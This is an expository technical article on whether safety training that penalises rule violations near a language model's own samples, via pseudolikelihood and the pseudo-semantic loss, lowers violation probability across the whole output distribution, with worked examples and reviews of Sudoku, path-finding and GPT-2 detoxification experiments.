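# When Safety Training Near a Model's Own Samples Secures Its Whole Output Distribution

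## Outputs, violations and what counts as local

A language model assigns a probability to every text that could follow a given prompt. Developers use safety training to make outputs that break a rule, such as abuse or instructions for making a poison, less likely. Some of this training is local. The trainer draws a sample from the model, collects the texts that differ from it only slightly, and penalises the model for the probability it gives to any of these that break the rule. But the rule covers every text the model can produce. The question of whether corrections near samples carry over to the whole distribution has a history in statistics. In the 1970s, Julian Besag proposed fitting models of many interdependent variables by predicting each variable from all the others.

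### Whole outputs and the violation set

Language models write in tokens, units about the size of a word or part of a word. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, the model computes a *next-token conditional*: the distribution of one token given only the tokens before it. The probability of a whole output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ is the product of these:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

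If a model gives the first token probability 0.2, and the second token probability 0.5 given the first, the two-token output has probability 0.1. Scoring a single output this way takes little compute.

The *violation set* $V$ contains the outputs that break the rule; every other output is allowed. The *violation probability* is the total probability that the model gives to $V$:

$$p(V \mid x) = \sum_{y \in V} p(y \mid x).$$

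Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the same construction for false statements. They split the plausible outputs into errors and valid outputs, and define the error rate as the total probability of the errors. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call the total probability of harmful answers the query-risk. In practice, they determine the violation set with a classifier that scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count scores of 0.75 and above as harmful.

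The sum over $V$ is hard to compute. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, were able to compute it exactly in one experiment because they limited outputs to two tokens. They trained DistilGPT2, a small open model, on the single prompt "This man is a", and counted an output as bad if it contained any token from a list made up mostly of swear words. One pass through the model gave the probability that the first token was on the list. They then had to compute the probability of a listed second token after each unlisted first token, which took about 50,000 evaluations. A third token would raise that to roughly 2.5 billion. A shortcut that works for general rules is unlikely. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*,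 note that under an autoregressive model, computing the probability of even a constraint on a single variable is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

Trainers therefore work with samples, and training is *on-policy* when those samples come from the current model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, apply the term strictly. Under their definition, a sample from an earlier version of the model was on-policy when the trainer collected it but goes stale as training continues, even if someone rescores it. The choice of samples is separate from the choice of loss. In the experiments of *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), a student model learns to match a teacher model. The loss compares the same two models in both conditions, which differ only in whether the student or the teacher generated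 the text.

The *target distribution* $r$ is what the trainer wants the model's output distribution to become. One simple way to construct $r$ is to take the original model $p_0$, divide the probability of every violation by 1,000 and rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The allowed outputs keep their proportions to one another. If $p_0(V \mid x) = 0.02$, then $r(V \mid x)$ is about 0.00002.

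The trainer computes a loss on outputs sampled from $p$ and on outputs near them. The question is whether a low loss implies that $p(V \mid x)is low, or that $p$ is close to $r$ as a whole. Li, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative Masked Language Modeling*, study the general version for models that learn to fill in hidden tokens. They ask when learning the conditional probabilities also implies learning the joint distribution. Cai and Shi (2026), in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, ask how far the joint distribution can be from the truth when the conditionals are wrong by at most a given small amount.

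### Three meanings of "global"

"Global" can mean the whole output distribution for one prompt, the average over the training prompts, or behaviour on prompts the trainer never used. A model can easily be safe in one of these senses but not in another.

For one prompt, the quantity of interest is $p(V \mid x)$, and a single output is poor evidence about it. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they took one answer per request, choosing the most probable token at each step. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once. For many of these prompts, the violation probability was small but above zero.

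The average violation probability over training prompts is $\sum_x \mu(x)\, p(V \mid x)$, where $\mu(x)$ is the share of prompt $x$. This average can be low even when one prompt often leads to violations. Suppose a developer trains on 20,000 prompts, as Zhao and colleagues did in their larger experiments, and one prompt leads to a violation half the time while the others never do. The average is then 0.000025. Even when the probability is small for every prompt, a violation becomes likely over enough answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore separate the worst prompt's probability from the chance that at least one answer in a large batch is a violation. With a million prompts a day and a one-in-a-million chance of a violation on each, a developer should expect one violation a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any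 given day is about 63%.

Nothing in the mathematics of $p(\cdot \mid x)$ constrains $p(\cdot \mid x')$ for a prompt $x'$ outside the training set. Any link between the two distributions comes from the parameters that the network shares across prompts, and only experiments can show how strong it is. Zhao and colleagues tested on held-out prompts from the same source as their training data, which is an easier test than using prompts from a new source. Jones and colleagues list a shift in prompts between testing and deployment as one reason why evaluations miss failures, but they assume no such shift in order to study scale alone. The theorems about pseudolikelihood concern the distribution for one prompt. They extend to an average over training prompts if their conditions hold for each prompt, but they do not cover new prompts.

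### Measuring distance between distributions

The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{r(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and its value depends on their order. Suppose the only outcomes are violation and no violation, and the model $p$ gives a violation probability 0.05 while the target $r$ gives it 0.001. With natural logarithms, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r) = 0.05 \ln 50 + 0.95 \ln(0.95/0.999)$, which is about 0.148. In the other order it is about 0.046. Putting the model first weights each discrepancy by the model's own probability, so it penalizes the model for outputs that are very unlikely under the target. Song and Zheng call this order the reverse KL, and the order with the target first the forward KL.

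Merging outputs into groups never increases the KL divergence. If the divergence between the whole distributions $p$ and $r$ is small, their violation probabilities must therefore be close, so a bound on the KL divergence is useful for safety. Zhao and colleagues also follow the common practice of subtracting from the training reward a multiple of the model's KL divergence from the original model, which keeps training from producing degenerate text. If the reward is a fixed penalty on every violation and zero elsewhere, the best model under that objective is the target described above, the original model with the probability of every violation scaled down by the same factor.

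### Two tokens that usually agree

An output of two binary tokens can illustrate most of the theory. Suppose the tokens disagree with probability $d$, so that 00 and 11 each have probability $(1-d)/2$, and 01 and 10 each have probability $d/2$. For $d = 0.1$, these probabilities are 0.45 and 0.05. The violation probability is then 0.1 if the rule requires the tokens to agree, and 0.45 if it forbids 11.

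A *single-position conditional* is the distribution of one token given all the other tokens, before and after it. To find it, hold the other tokens fixed and compare the outputs that remain:

$$p(y_i \mid y_{-i}) = \frac{p(y)}{\sum_{y_i'} p(y_i', y_{-i})},$$

where $y_{-i}$ stands for every token except the one at position $i$. Given that the second token is 0, the first is 0 with probability $0.45/(0.45+0.05) = 0.9$. By symmetry every single-position conditional in the example gives 0.9 to agreement and 0.1 to disagreement. The next-token conditionals are different. A model writing from left to right gives the first token probability 0.5 for either value, because it has no second token to look at yet, and only at the second position does the figure of 0.9 appear.

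These conditionals compare an output only with others in its *one-edit neighbourhood*, the set of sequences that differ from it in at most one position. The neighbourhood of 00 contains 00, 01 and 10, but not 11. For realistic text, the neighbourhood is a tiny fraction of all possible sequences. With 50,000 possible tokens and a length of 100, a sequence has about five million one-edit neighbours, while the number of possible sequences has roughly 470 digits.

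### Besag's shortcut

The *pseudolikelihood* of an output is the product of its single-position conditionals, used in place of its true probability. For the two-token example with $d = 0.1$, the pseudolikelihood is as follows.

| Output | True probability | Pseudolikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.45 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| 11 | 0.45 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| 01 | 0.05 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |

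The right-hand column adds up to 1.64, so it is not a probability distribution. It exaggerates the dependence between the tokens because each token is evidence for the other, and the product counts that evidence twice. The two columns match only when the tokens are independent, at $d = 0.5$.

Besag accepted this defect for the sake of computation. *Julian Besag FRS, 1945–2010* (Green, 2011) reproduces pages from the original papers. The 1974 paper deals with spatial data, mainly from plant ecology. One example is a rectangular array of tomato plants in which insects spread the disease spotted wilt. Sick plants cluster, so the plants are not independent. A natural model gives each pattern of healthy and sick plants a weight $w(y)$ and sets $p(y) = w(y)/Z$, where the normalising constant $Z$ is the sum of the weights of all patterns. A ten-by-ten plot has $2^{100}$ patterns, about $10^{30}$.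 Maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting the model, requires recomputing $Z$ for every parameter value tried. *Calibration of conditional composite likelihood for Bayesian inference on Gibbs random fields* (2015) describes the likelihood as intractable for all but trivially small graphs.

$Z$ cancels in a single-position conditional. The formula divides one weight by the sum of the two weights for a single plant's possible states, with all other plants held fixed. In the two-token example, if agreement has weight 9 and disagreement has weight 1, the conditional probability of agreement is $9/(9+1) = 0.9$, calculated without using $Z$, which is 20. Besag's first method, called coding in the 1974 paper, already used this fact, but it kept only sites that were not neighbours of one another. These were at best half the sites on the simplest lattices, and nearer 30% in typical geographical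 data. The 1975 paper instead multiplied the conditionals of all the sites. Besag introduced this as "perhaps the most naive approach" and conceded that the product is not the true likelihood unless the sites are independent, but expected it to generally give better estimates than coding.

The standard test case for such methods is the Ising model, which physicists developed to explain magnetism and statisticians now use for spatial data, images and neural networks. It has $N$ variables $\sigma_i$, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. *Inference in Ising Models* (Bhattacharya and Mukherjee, 2015) gives the probability of a configuration as proportional to $\exp\left(\tfrac{\beta}{2} \sum_{i,j} J_{ij} \sigma_i \sigma_j\right)$. The coupling $J_{ij}$ sets how strongly variables $i$ and $j$ tend to agree, and $\beta$, the inverse temperature, scales all the couplings. At $\beta = 0$ the variables are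 independent; with positive couplings, a large $\beta$ makes them mostly take the same value. The conditional for one variable depends on the others only through the weighted sum $m_i = \sum_j J_{ij}\sigma_j$, and the odds of $+1$ against $-1$ are $e^{2\beta m_i}$. The two-token example is the Ising model with $N = 2$ and $J_{12} = 1$, and $d = 0.1$ corresponds to $\beta = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. In larger Ising models, a researcher can raise $\beta$ to move from independence to strong dependence and see where a local method fails.

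A language model has no unknown $Z$, because each next-token conditional already sums to 1. But computing the violation probability still requires an exponential sum over every output in $V$. Ahmed and colleagues therefore borrowed pseudolikelihood for their pseudo-semantic loss, which replaces that sum with a calculation around one sample.

Li and colleagues point out that minimising the expected pseudolikelihood loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the true conditionals and the model's, averaged over contexts drawn from the data. The *local error* between two distributions is an average of this kind. If the model has $d = 0.1$ and the target has $d = 0.01$, every context compares the pair (0.9, 0.1) with the pair (0.99, 0.01), and the local error is about 0.144 with the model as the first argument of the KL divergence. In on-policy training the contexts come from the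 model's own samples, so contexts the model hardly ever produces get almost no weight in the average.

### Moving by single redraws

The *Gibbs sampler*, also called Glauber dynamics, produces samples of whole outputs from single-position conditionals. Besag and Green (1993) credit it to a 1984 paper by Geman and Geman. It picks one position at random, redraws that token from its single-position conditional, and repeats. In the two-token example with $d = 0.1$, a sampler at 00 stays there with probability 0.9 and moves to 01 or 10 with probability 0.05 each. From 01, it moves to 00 or 11 with probability 0.45 each and stays at 01 with probability 0.1. These moves leave the true distribution unchanged. For example, the share at 00 after one step is $0.45 \times 0.9$ from outputs that stayed, plus $0.05 \times 0.45$ from each of 01 and 10, which adds up to 0.45 again.

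No single redraw leads from 00 to 11. The sampler has to pass through a disagreement (01 or 10) first, and at $d = 0.001$ it leaves 00 about once in a thousand steps. Statisticians call likely outputs separated by unlikely ones modes, and 00 and 11 are the simplest case. The rarer the outputs between two modes, the less any single-position conditional depends on how the probability is divided between them.

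## Penalising the one-edit neighbourhood of a sample

Penalising a model for violations near its own samples goes back to the pseudo-semantic loss, which Ahmed and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. They work in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules. A typical rule is that no row of a Sudoku grid repeats a digit, or that a text contains no word from a given list.

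They started from the semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues had proposed in 2018. Write $A$ for the set of allowed outputs, so that $A$ and the violation set $V$ together make up everything the model can write. The semantic loss is

$$-\log \sum_{y \in A} p(y),$$

the negative logarithm of the probability that an output obeys the rule. It is about 0.105 when the violation probability is 0.1, and it reaches zero only when the violation probability does. Ordinary language-model training belongs to the same family. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, show that it is the special case in which the rule demands exactly the tokens of the observed text.

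A trainer who could compute this loss would not need a local method, because the loss measures the violation probability over the whole distribution.

### Why the exact sum is out of reach

The semantic loss was designed for networks that predict each output variable independently of the others, for which the sum is often easy to compute. If each of 20 tokens independently has a 1% chance of being on a banned list, the chance that none of them is on it is $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.82. If the constraint is that the last word is "love", the network has already computed the probability.

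Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, explain why it is difficult to compute the probability that a language model's text ends in "love". The last word depends on everything before it, so the calculation has to add up the probabilities of all the texts that end that way. For a text of 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, there are about $10^{89}$ possible beginnings.

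There is probably no efficient method that avoids the enumeration for every model, either. For any logical formula over $n$ true-or-false variables, consider a model that writes $n$ random bits, then "yes" if those bits make the formula true and "no" otherwise. Every next-token conditional of this model is easy to compute. But the probability that it ends with "yes" is the number of solutions of the formula divided by $2^n$, so computing that probability also gives the number of solutions. The problem is therefore #P-hard, even for this rule about a single token. This is a worst-case result, and particular pairs of model and rule may be easier.

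A trainer can still estimate the violation probability by drawing outputs and counting the violations. But the count does not vary smoothly with the model's parameters, so the trainer cannot differentiate it directly. The count is also zero for any sample without violations, regardless of what else the model might have written. Ahmed and colleagues wanted to compute a smooth quantity from each sample that also accounts for nearby outputs.

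### From one sample to a loss

Their algorithm has six steps.

1. Sample an output $\tilde y$ of $n$ tokens from the model.
2. For each position, make one copy of $\tilde y$ for every token in the vocabulary, with that token in that position and the rest unchanged.
3. Compute the model's probability for each copy.
4. At each position, divide the probability of each copy by the total over the copies for that position. The results are the single-position conditionals $p(y_i \mid \tilde y_{-i})$.
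5. Multiply the conditionals of all positions together, as if the tokens were independent, and sum this product over every allowed sequence.
6. Take the negative logarithm.

In one formula, the loss for the sample is

$$\mathcal{L}(\tilde y) = -\log \sum_{y \in A} \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid \tilde y_{-i}).$$

The third step takes most of the compute. A language model supplies next-token conditionals, but the algorithm needs single-position ones. If a trainer replaces the third token, the probabilities of all the later tokens change, and the model has to score them again for each candidate. Only the last position avoids this rescoring, because nothing follows it. For an output of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,257, the algorithm makes 1,005,140 copies of one sample. That is a lot for a single training step, but the number grows linearly with output length, while the number of terms in the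 exact sum grows exponentially. For three tokens, the surrogate would need about 150,000 copies, compared with 2.5 billion evaluations for Zhao and colleagues' exact method.

The number of allowed sequences in the fifth step is still astronomical, but the product treats the tokens as independent, so the calculation is again easy. Ahmed and colleagues turn the rule into a *logical circuit*, a network of AND and OR gates in which the inputs of an AND gate concern different positions and the inputs of an OR gate can never be true together. Replacing each AND by multiplication and each OR by addition then gives the sum in a single pass. For the rule that two binary tokens must agree, the circuit is "both are 0, or both are 1". If each token is 0 with probability 0.9, this gives $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. For a banned phrase of two words, a circuit can process the positions in order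 and keep two running totals, one for sequences that have just produced the first word and one for all the others. A sequence drops out of both totals if the second word follows the first.

The circuit uses only additions and multiplications, so the trainer can differentiate the loss with respect to the model's parameters. The derivative passes through the conditionals and treats the sample as fixed, which matters when the model has several separate modes.

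Some rules have no circuit of manageable size. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues distinguish rules about which words appear where from rules about properties such as toxicity or politeness, which in practice only another neural network can judge. Turning even one artificial neuron into a circuit of the required kind is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Much safety training is about such properties. To use the pseudo-semantic loss for one of them, a trainer needs a substitute rule that a circuit can express, such as a word list.

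### How far the product reaches

The distribution inside the loss, $q_{\tilde y}(y) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid \tilde y_{-i})$, differs from Besag's pseudolikelihood only in what it conditions on. Besag's product conditions each token of an output on that output's other tokens, and in the two-token example the four products added up to 1.64. $q_{\tilde y}$ uses the sample $\tilde y$ as the context for every candidate $y$, so the products add up to 1. It is therefore a proper distribution and can serve as a local surrogate for the model.

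The conditionals come from single edits, but their product also gives probability to sequences many edits away. Suppose the conditional at each of 20 positions gives the sampled token a probability of 0.9. The surrogate then gives the sample itself a probability of $0.9^{20}$, or 0.12, and the sequences that differ from it in exactly one position a total of 0.27. The remaining 0.61 lies on sequences with two or more changes. The model has scored none of these, so the surrogate guesses their probabilities by assuming that each change is independent of the others. The guess is poor when two changes make sense only together. In standard English, "the dog barks" and "the dogs bark" are both correct, but "the dogs barks" and "the dog bark" are errors. Each conditional therefore gives the plural form a low probability, and multiplying the two makes the probability of "the dogs bark" too low.

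Sudoku requires this extra reach. Changing one cell of a correctly completed grid always puts a digit in a row that already contains it, so a correct grid has no correct one-edit neighbours. Similarly, no single edit repairs a sample with two swapped digits, so a loss summed only over one-edit neighbours would include no allowed grid to reward. The product includes the grid with both digits corrected, though it estimates each correction while the other cell is still wrong.

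The two-token example allows an exact comparison. With $d = 0.1$ and the rule that the tokens must agree, the true probability of compliance is 0.90. At the sample 00, each token's conditional gives 0.9 to 0 and 0.1 to 1. At the sample 01, each conditional gives 0.9 to the value that matches the other token, which is 1 for the first token and 0 for the second.

| Output | Model | Surrogate from sample 00 | Surrogate from sample 01 |
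|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 11 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Total for allowed outputs | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The samples 11 and 10 give the mirror images of the last two columns. The model produces an agreeing sample 90% of the time, so the surrogate's average probability of compliance is

$$0.9 \times 0.82 + 0.1 \times 0.18 = 0.756.$$

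The surrogate gives a violation probability of 0.244, but the true value is 0.1. In the last column, it assigns a probability of only 0.01 to the sample and most of its probability to 10, which is two edits away and also breaks the rule.

The error matters little for this rule. The surrogate's average violation probability is $3d - 6d^2 + 4d^3$, about three times the true value when $d$ is small. This average increases with $d$ for all $d$ below 0.5, so training that lowers it also lowers the true violation probability.

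The surrogate can also underestimate a violation. If the rule forbids 11, which the model writes 45% of the time, the surrogate's average probability for the violation is only 0.378. Estimates from single samples are further off. After the sample 00, the surrogate gives 11 a probability of 0.01, and the loss is also about 0.01, close to its minimum. Nearly all the pressure on the model comes from samples of 11 itself.

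### Redrawing one token or all of them

The gap between 0.90 and 0.756 arises because a step of the Gibbs sampler, which redraws one token, leaves the model's distribution unchanged. The probability of agreement therefore stays at 0.90.

Drawing from the surrogate amounts to redrawing all the tokens at once, each conditioned on the old values of the others. From 01, each token is likely to switch to the other's old value, so the most likely result is 10. One round of redrawing lowers the probability that the tokens agree from 0.9 to 0.756, and a second lowers it to 0.664. With further rounds it approaches 0.5, where the tokens are independent. Redrawing the tokens one at a time would keep the probability at 0.9.

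*A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Deep Generative Models with Logical Constraints* (2023), a workshop paper by the same three researchers, relates their method to hogwild Gibbs sampling, in which several processors redraw different positions without waiting for each other's results. It also relates the method to contrastive divergence, an older way of training a model by comparing data with the outputs of a few Gibbs steps.

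Averages over one-token redraws would avoid this distortion. They would not need a circuit either, since the trainer could add up the conditional probabilities of the allowed copies. But they would not reach far enough for Sudoku, because a one-token redraw can never correct a grid with two swapped digits.

Ahmed and colleagues compared the surrogate with GPT-2 to see how closely it follows a real model. They measured entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify one output. The surrogate's entropy averaged 35.08 bits, against 80.89 bits for GPT-2. A uniform distribution over about 36 billion texts would have the same entropy as the surrogate, while matching GPT-2's entropy would take about $2 \times 10^{24}$ texts. The surrogate is therefore very local and covers a minute part of what GPT-2 can write. The KL divergence between the two was 4.8 bits, which Ahmed and colleagues take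 as a sign that the surrogate closely matches GPT-2 around the sample.

The surrogate can be accurate near the sample and still miss the rest of the distribution. In the two-token example with $d = 0.001$, the surrogate built from the sample 00 almost never produces 11, although the model does so half the time. The KL divergence is only about 1 bit with the surrogate first, because the surrogate's outputs are all likely under the model, but about 9 bits with the model first. Ahmed and colleagues give no general guarantee of the approximation's quality, and the case for the method rests on their training results.

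### Sudoku and shortest paths

For Sudoku, Ahmed and colleagues used 10,000 puzzles with ten missing entries each, 9,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The model was a small five-layer recurrent network that filled in the grid one entry at a time. They added the pseudo-semantic loss to the usual training loss with a weight of 0.01 or 0.05. The rule disallowed any grid with a repeated digit in a row, column or square. The share of completed test grids that were valid was 22.4% without the added loss and 28.2% with it. On 1,000 puzzles, that difference is about three times its standard error, so the choice of test puzzles is unlikely to explain it. But about 72% of the grids still broke the rule with the added loss, even though the model had only ten cells to fill in each.

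In the second experiment, the model had to find the minimum-weight path across terrain maps from the computer game Warcraft II. The rule required only that the output form a connected path. The share of valid paths rose from 76.6% to 79.0%, so violations fell by about a tenth.

The pseudolikelihood approximation may not be the main reason for such modest results. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) tests the ordinary semantic loss, for which the network's outputs are independent and the sum is exact. This loss seldom brought the share of predictions that obey the rules to 100%, and on Sudoku the share was between 23% and 42%. The models and puzzles differ from those of 2023, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the results suggest that much of the shortfall comes from using a penalty at all, since a penalty competes with the other training loss and guarantees nothing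 at the end of training. The paper also tests a method that builds the rule into the prediction step, so it does not depend on the strength of a penalty.

### Detoxifying GPT-2

The third experiment is the closest to safety training. Ahmed and colleagues used GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that was already small by 2023 standards. Their rule was that the output may not contain any word on a public list of obscene and offensive words. GPT-2's tokeniser encodes a word differently depending on whether a space comes before it, so one listed word can correspond to more than one string of tokens.

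The experiment compared GPT-2, GPT-2 trained with SGEAT, and GPT-2 trained with SGEAT plus the pseudo-semantic loss. In SGEAT, a model generates text and is then fine-tuned on the least toxic part of it. Each model generated 25 continuations of each test prompt, and an automatic classifier scored them for toxicity. The toxicity probability in the table is the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

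| Model | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.11% | 25.85 |
| SGEAT | 14.05% | 28.72 |
| SGEAT with the pseudo-semantic loss | 9.80% | 28.14 |

The loss removed almost a third of the toxicity that SGEAT had left, and perplexity improved slightly. However, SGEAT's fine-tuning on filtered text accounts for 20.1 of the 24.3 percentage points by which toxicity fell between the first row and the last.

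The classifier judged the whole continuation, not only whether it contained a listed word, so the model seems to have learned something about toxic text beyond the list. How much is unclear, because listed words are common in toxic text and removing them would by itself lower many of the scores. Any such generalisation comes from the network's shared parameters, because the loss does not penalise an insult made up entirely of permitted words.

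Considerable toxicity remained. Of the toxic prompts, 20.07% still drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. These percentages refer to batches of 25, so they are not violation probabilities in the sense used so far. If every prompt had the same chance of a toxic continuation, the overall figure of 9.80% would correspond to about 0.41% per continuation. Some prompts are surely worse than others, so the average chance must be higher than that.

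Ahmed and colleagues centred the loss on toxic texts that GPT-2 had generated beforehand, rather than on fresh samples from the model in training. They also limited the alternative words to the top 10 good ones and the top 470 toxic ones, which cuts the number of copies for a 20-token text from about a million to 9,600. Because the centres were toxic, every training step had violations nearby, whereas most fresh samples from a model that writes toxic text in one continuation out of a hundred would have harmless neighbourhoods. The result is good evidence that corrections around known violations can lower toxicity on other prompts. It is weaker evidence for the on-policy procedure in the six steps above, which places corrections around the model's current samples.

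The three experiments gave early results on small models with short outputs. The violation probability fell in all three, but it did not come near zero in any of them.

### Citations and alternatives since 2025

Later researchers have cited the pseudo-semantic loss more than they have trained with it. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, mention it in one clause as the extension of semantic loss to autoregressive models. Richardson and colleagues list it among a handful of semantic-loss methods for training language models, but their framework uses the probability of satisfying a rule to evaluate models that others have already trained. They also correct for chance, because a model that has learned nothing about a loose rule can still satisfy it with high probability. For example, two random bits agree half the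 time, so a compliance of 0.756 is only about halfway between chance and perfect compliance. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues used the local surrogate during text generation instead of training.

The wider approach of applying logical rules to sequence models during training is also still uncommon. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, observe that most work applies the rules at generation time, and that only a few methods, including the pseudo-semantic loss, apply them during training. Their method, for agents that plan routes through a grid, estimates compliance with the rules from sampled sequences.

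That method builds on *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (Mezini, Umili and colleagues, 2025), which covers predicting how a business or hospital process will continue. Their global loss is an alternative to using edits around a sample. The model generates complete sequences in a softened, differentiable form, and an automaton, which reads a sequence step by step, computes how far each one satisfies the rule. The average over samples estimates the probability of compliance without a pseudolikelihood. Their local loss penalises the model at each step for moving into a state from which no continuation can satisfy the rule. It works only for rules that have such states, unlike "at least one blood test must take place", which can still be satisfied at any point before the sequence ends.

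Both losses came close to full compliance in Mezini and colleagues' tests. On records of sepsis patients, with 40% noise in the training data, 63.2% of a transformer's predictions satisfied the rules without a logical loss, compared with 99.1% with the global loss and 98.9% with the local one. On another dataset with the same noise level, the global loss raised compliance from 91.6% to 100% but lowered the predictions' similarity to the real sequences from 91.5% to 81.2%. The local loss reached 98.6% compliance there, with similarity at 92.9%. These percentages are far higher than those for Sudoku, but the rules are simpler and there are far fewer possible events than tokens in a language model. The tests also took the most probable event at every step, so the figures cover only one output per case, not the rest of the distribution. Angell and colleagues sampled Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly and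 showed how many violations such a test can miss.

*Constraint-Aware Training* (2026) takes a third route, for rules that an analysis of the text so far can check before each new token. If $S$ is the set of tokens that the analysis permits after a context $c$, the ordinary loss for a permitted token $y$ splits into two parts:

$$-\log p(y \mid c) = -\log p(S \mid c) - \log \frac{p(y \mid c)}{p(S \mid c)}.$$

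The first part depends only on the total probability of permitted tokens, and the second on how the model divides that total among them. Both need only the next-token conditionals that the model already computes, so the trainer does not need the million copies. This works only if violations of the rule can be identified one token at a time, which is possible for a word list but not for a ban on poisoning instructions.

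## When single-position conditionals determine the whole distribution

If local training succeeds completely, every single-position conditional of the model equals the target's, and the whole distribution is usually right as well. It can be wrong only if the possible outputs fall into groups that no series of single edits connects, because the conditionals then do not determine the total probability of each group.

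### Ratios along a path of single edits

Take two outputs that differ only at position $i$. Their conditionals at that position have the same denominator, so dividing one by the other gives the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities. To compare outputs that differ in many positions, turn one into the other a token at a time and multiply the ratios. If $y$ and $z$ are outputs of $n$ tokens, and the tokens of $z$ give way to those of $y$ from left to right, the result is *Brook's lemma*:

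$$\frac{p(y)}{p(z)} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},\, z_{i+1},\dots,z_n)}{p(z_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},\, z_{i+1},\dots,z_n)}.$$

The factor for position $i$ is the probability of the mixed output $y_1 \dots y_i\, z_{i+1} \dots z_n$ divided by the probability of the mixed output one step earlier. When the factors are multiplied, the probability of each intermediate output appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so these terms cancel and only $p(y)$ and $p(z)$ remain. The edits can be made in any order, so there are $n!$ versions of the formula, as Waagepetersen (2023) points out in *Markov random fields I*.

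In the two-token example with $d = 0.1$, one path from 00 to 11 goes through 10. The first edit multiplies the probability by $0.1/0.9 = 1/9$ and the second multiplies it by $0.9/0.1 = 9$, so 11 is as likely as 00. The outputs 01 and 10 are each a ninth as likely as 00. Since the four probabilities add up to 1, $p(00) = 1/(1 + 1 + 1/9 + 1/9) = 0.45$, which gives $p(11) = 0.45$ and $p(01) = p(10) = 0.05$.

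The same calculation works for any distribution that gives every output a positive probability, so two such distributions with the same single-position conditionals are identical and have the same violation probability. The lemma does not reduce the computation needed to find that probability.

### Outputs that no path connects

Now set $d = 0$, so that the tokens always agree. Let 00 have probability $\lambda$ and 11 have probability $1 - \lambda$. Given either token, the other is certain to match it, so the conditionals are the same for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Brook's lemma no longer applies, because every path from 00 to 11 passes through an output of probability zero, which puts a zero in the denominator of the second factor.

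If a safety rule forbids 11 and the original model gives 00 and 11 a probability of 0.5 each, the target that divides violations by 1,000 gives 11 a probability of about 0.001. The model and the target still have identical single-position conditionals, so the local error is zero before training begins, even though the model's violation probability is 500 times the target's.

Besag avoided such cases by assuming *positivity*, which in Green's summary means that any combination of values that can occur locally can also occur globally. The example violates positivity because each token can be 0 or 1 but the combination 01 cannot occur. Besag needed the assumption for the Hammersley–Clifford theorem. Under this theorem, if each variable depends directly only on its neighbours, the joint probability is a product of factors, and the variables in each factor are all neighbours of one another.

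Positivity is sufficient for identification but not necessary. *On compatibility of discrete full conditional distributions* (Yao, Chen and Wang, 2014) gives the exact condition for variables with finitely many values. It uses a graph with a point for every possible output and a line between two points if a given conditional fixes the ratio of their probabilities. With single-position conditionals, the lines connect outputs that differ in one position. The conditionals determine the joint distribution if and only if the graph is connected. If the graph has more than one component, the conditionals fix the proportions within each component, but the components can have any positive total probabilities that sum to 1.

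Allowing a few more outputs can be enough to connect a graph, as grammatical agreement shows. If the only possible outputs are "the dog barks" and "the dogs bark", they are two edits apart, so the conditionals don't determine their relative probability. If the past tense is also possible, a path runs from "the dog barks" to "the dog barked" to "the dogs barked" to "the dogs bark", changing one word at a time and using only correct sentences. Suppose these four sentences have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The ratios along the path are $3/4$, $1/3$ and 2, and their product is $1/2$, which is the correct ratio of the last sentence's probability to the first's. The errors "the dogs barks" and "the dog bark" can have probability zero without affecting the result.

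A distribution over only correct Sudoku grids is the opposite extreme. Changing one cell of a correct grid never produces another correct grid, so each grid is its own component. Each single-position conditional gives probability 1 to the digit already in the cell, so the conditionals are compatible with every way of dividing probability among the grids.

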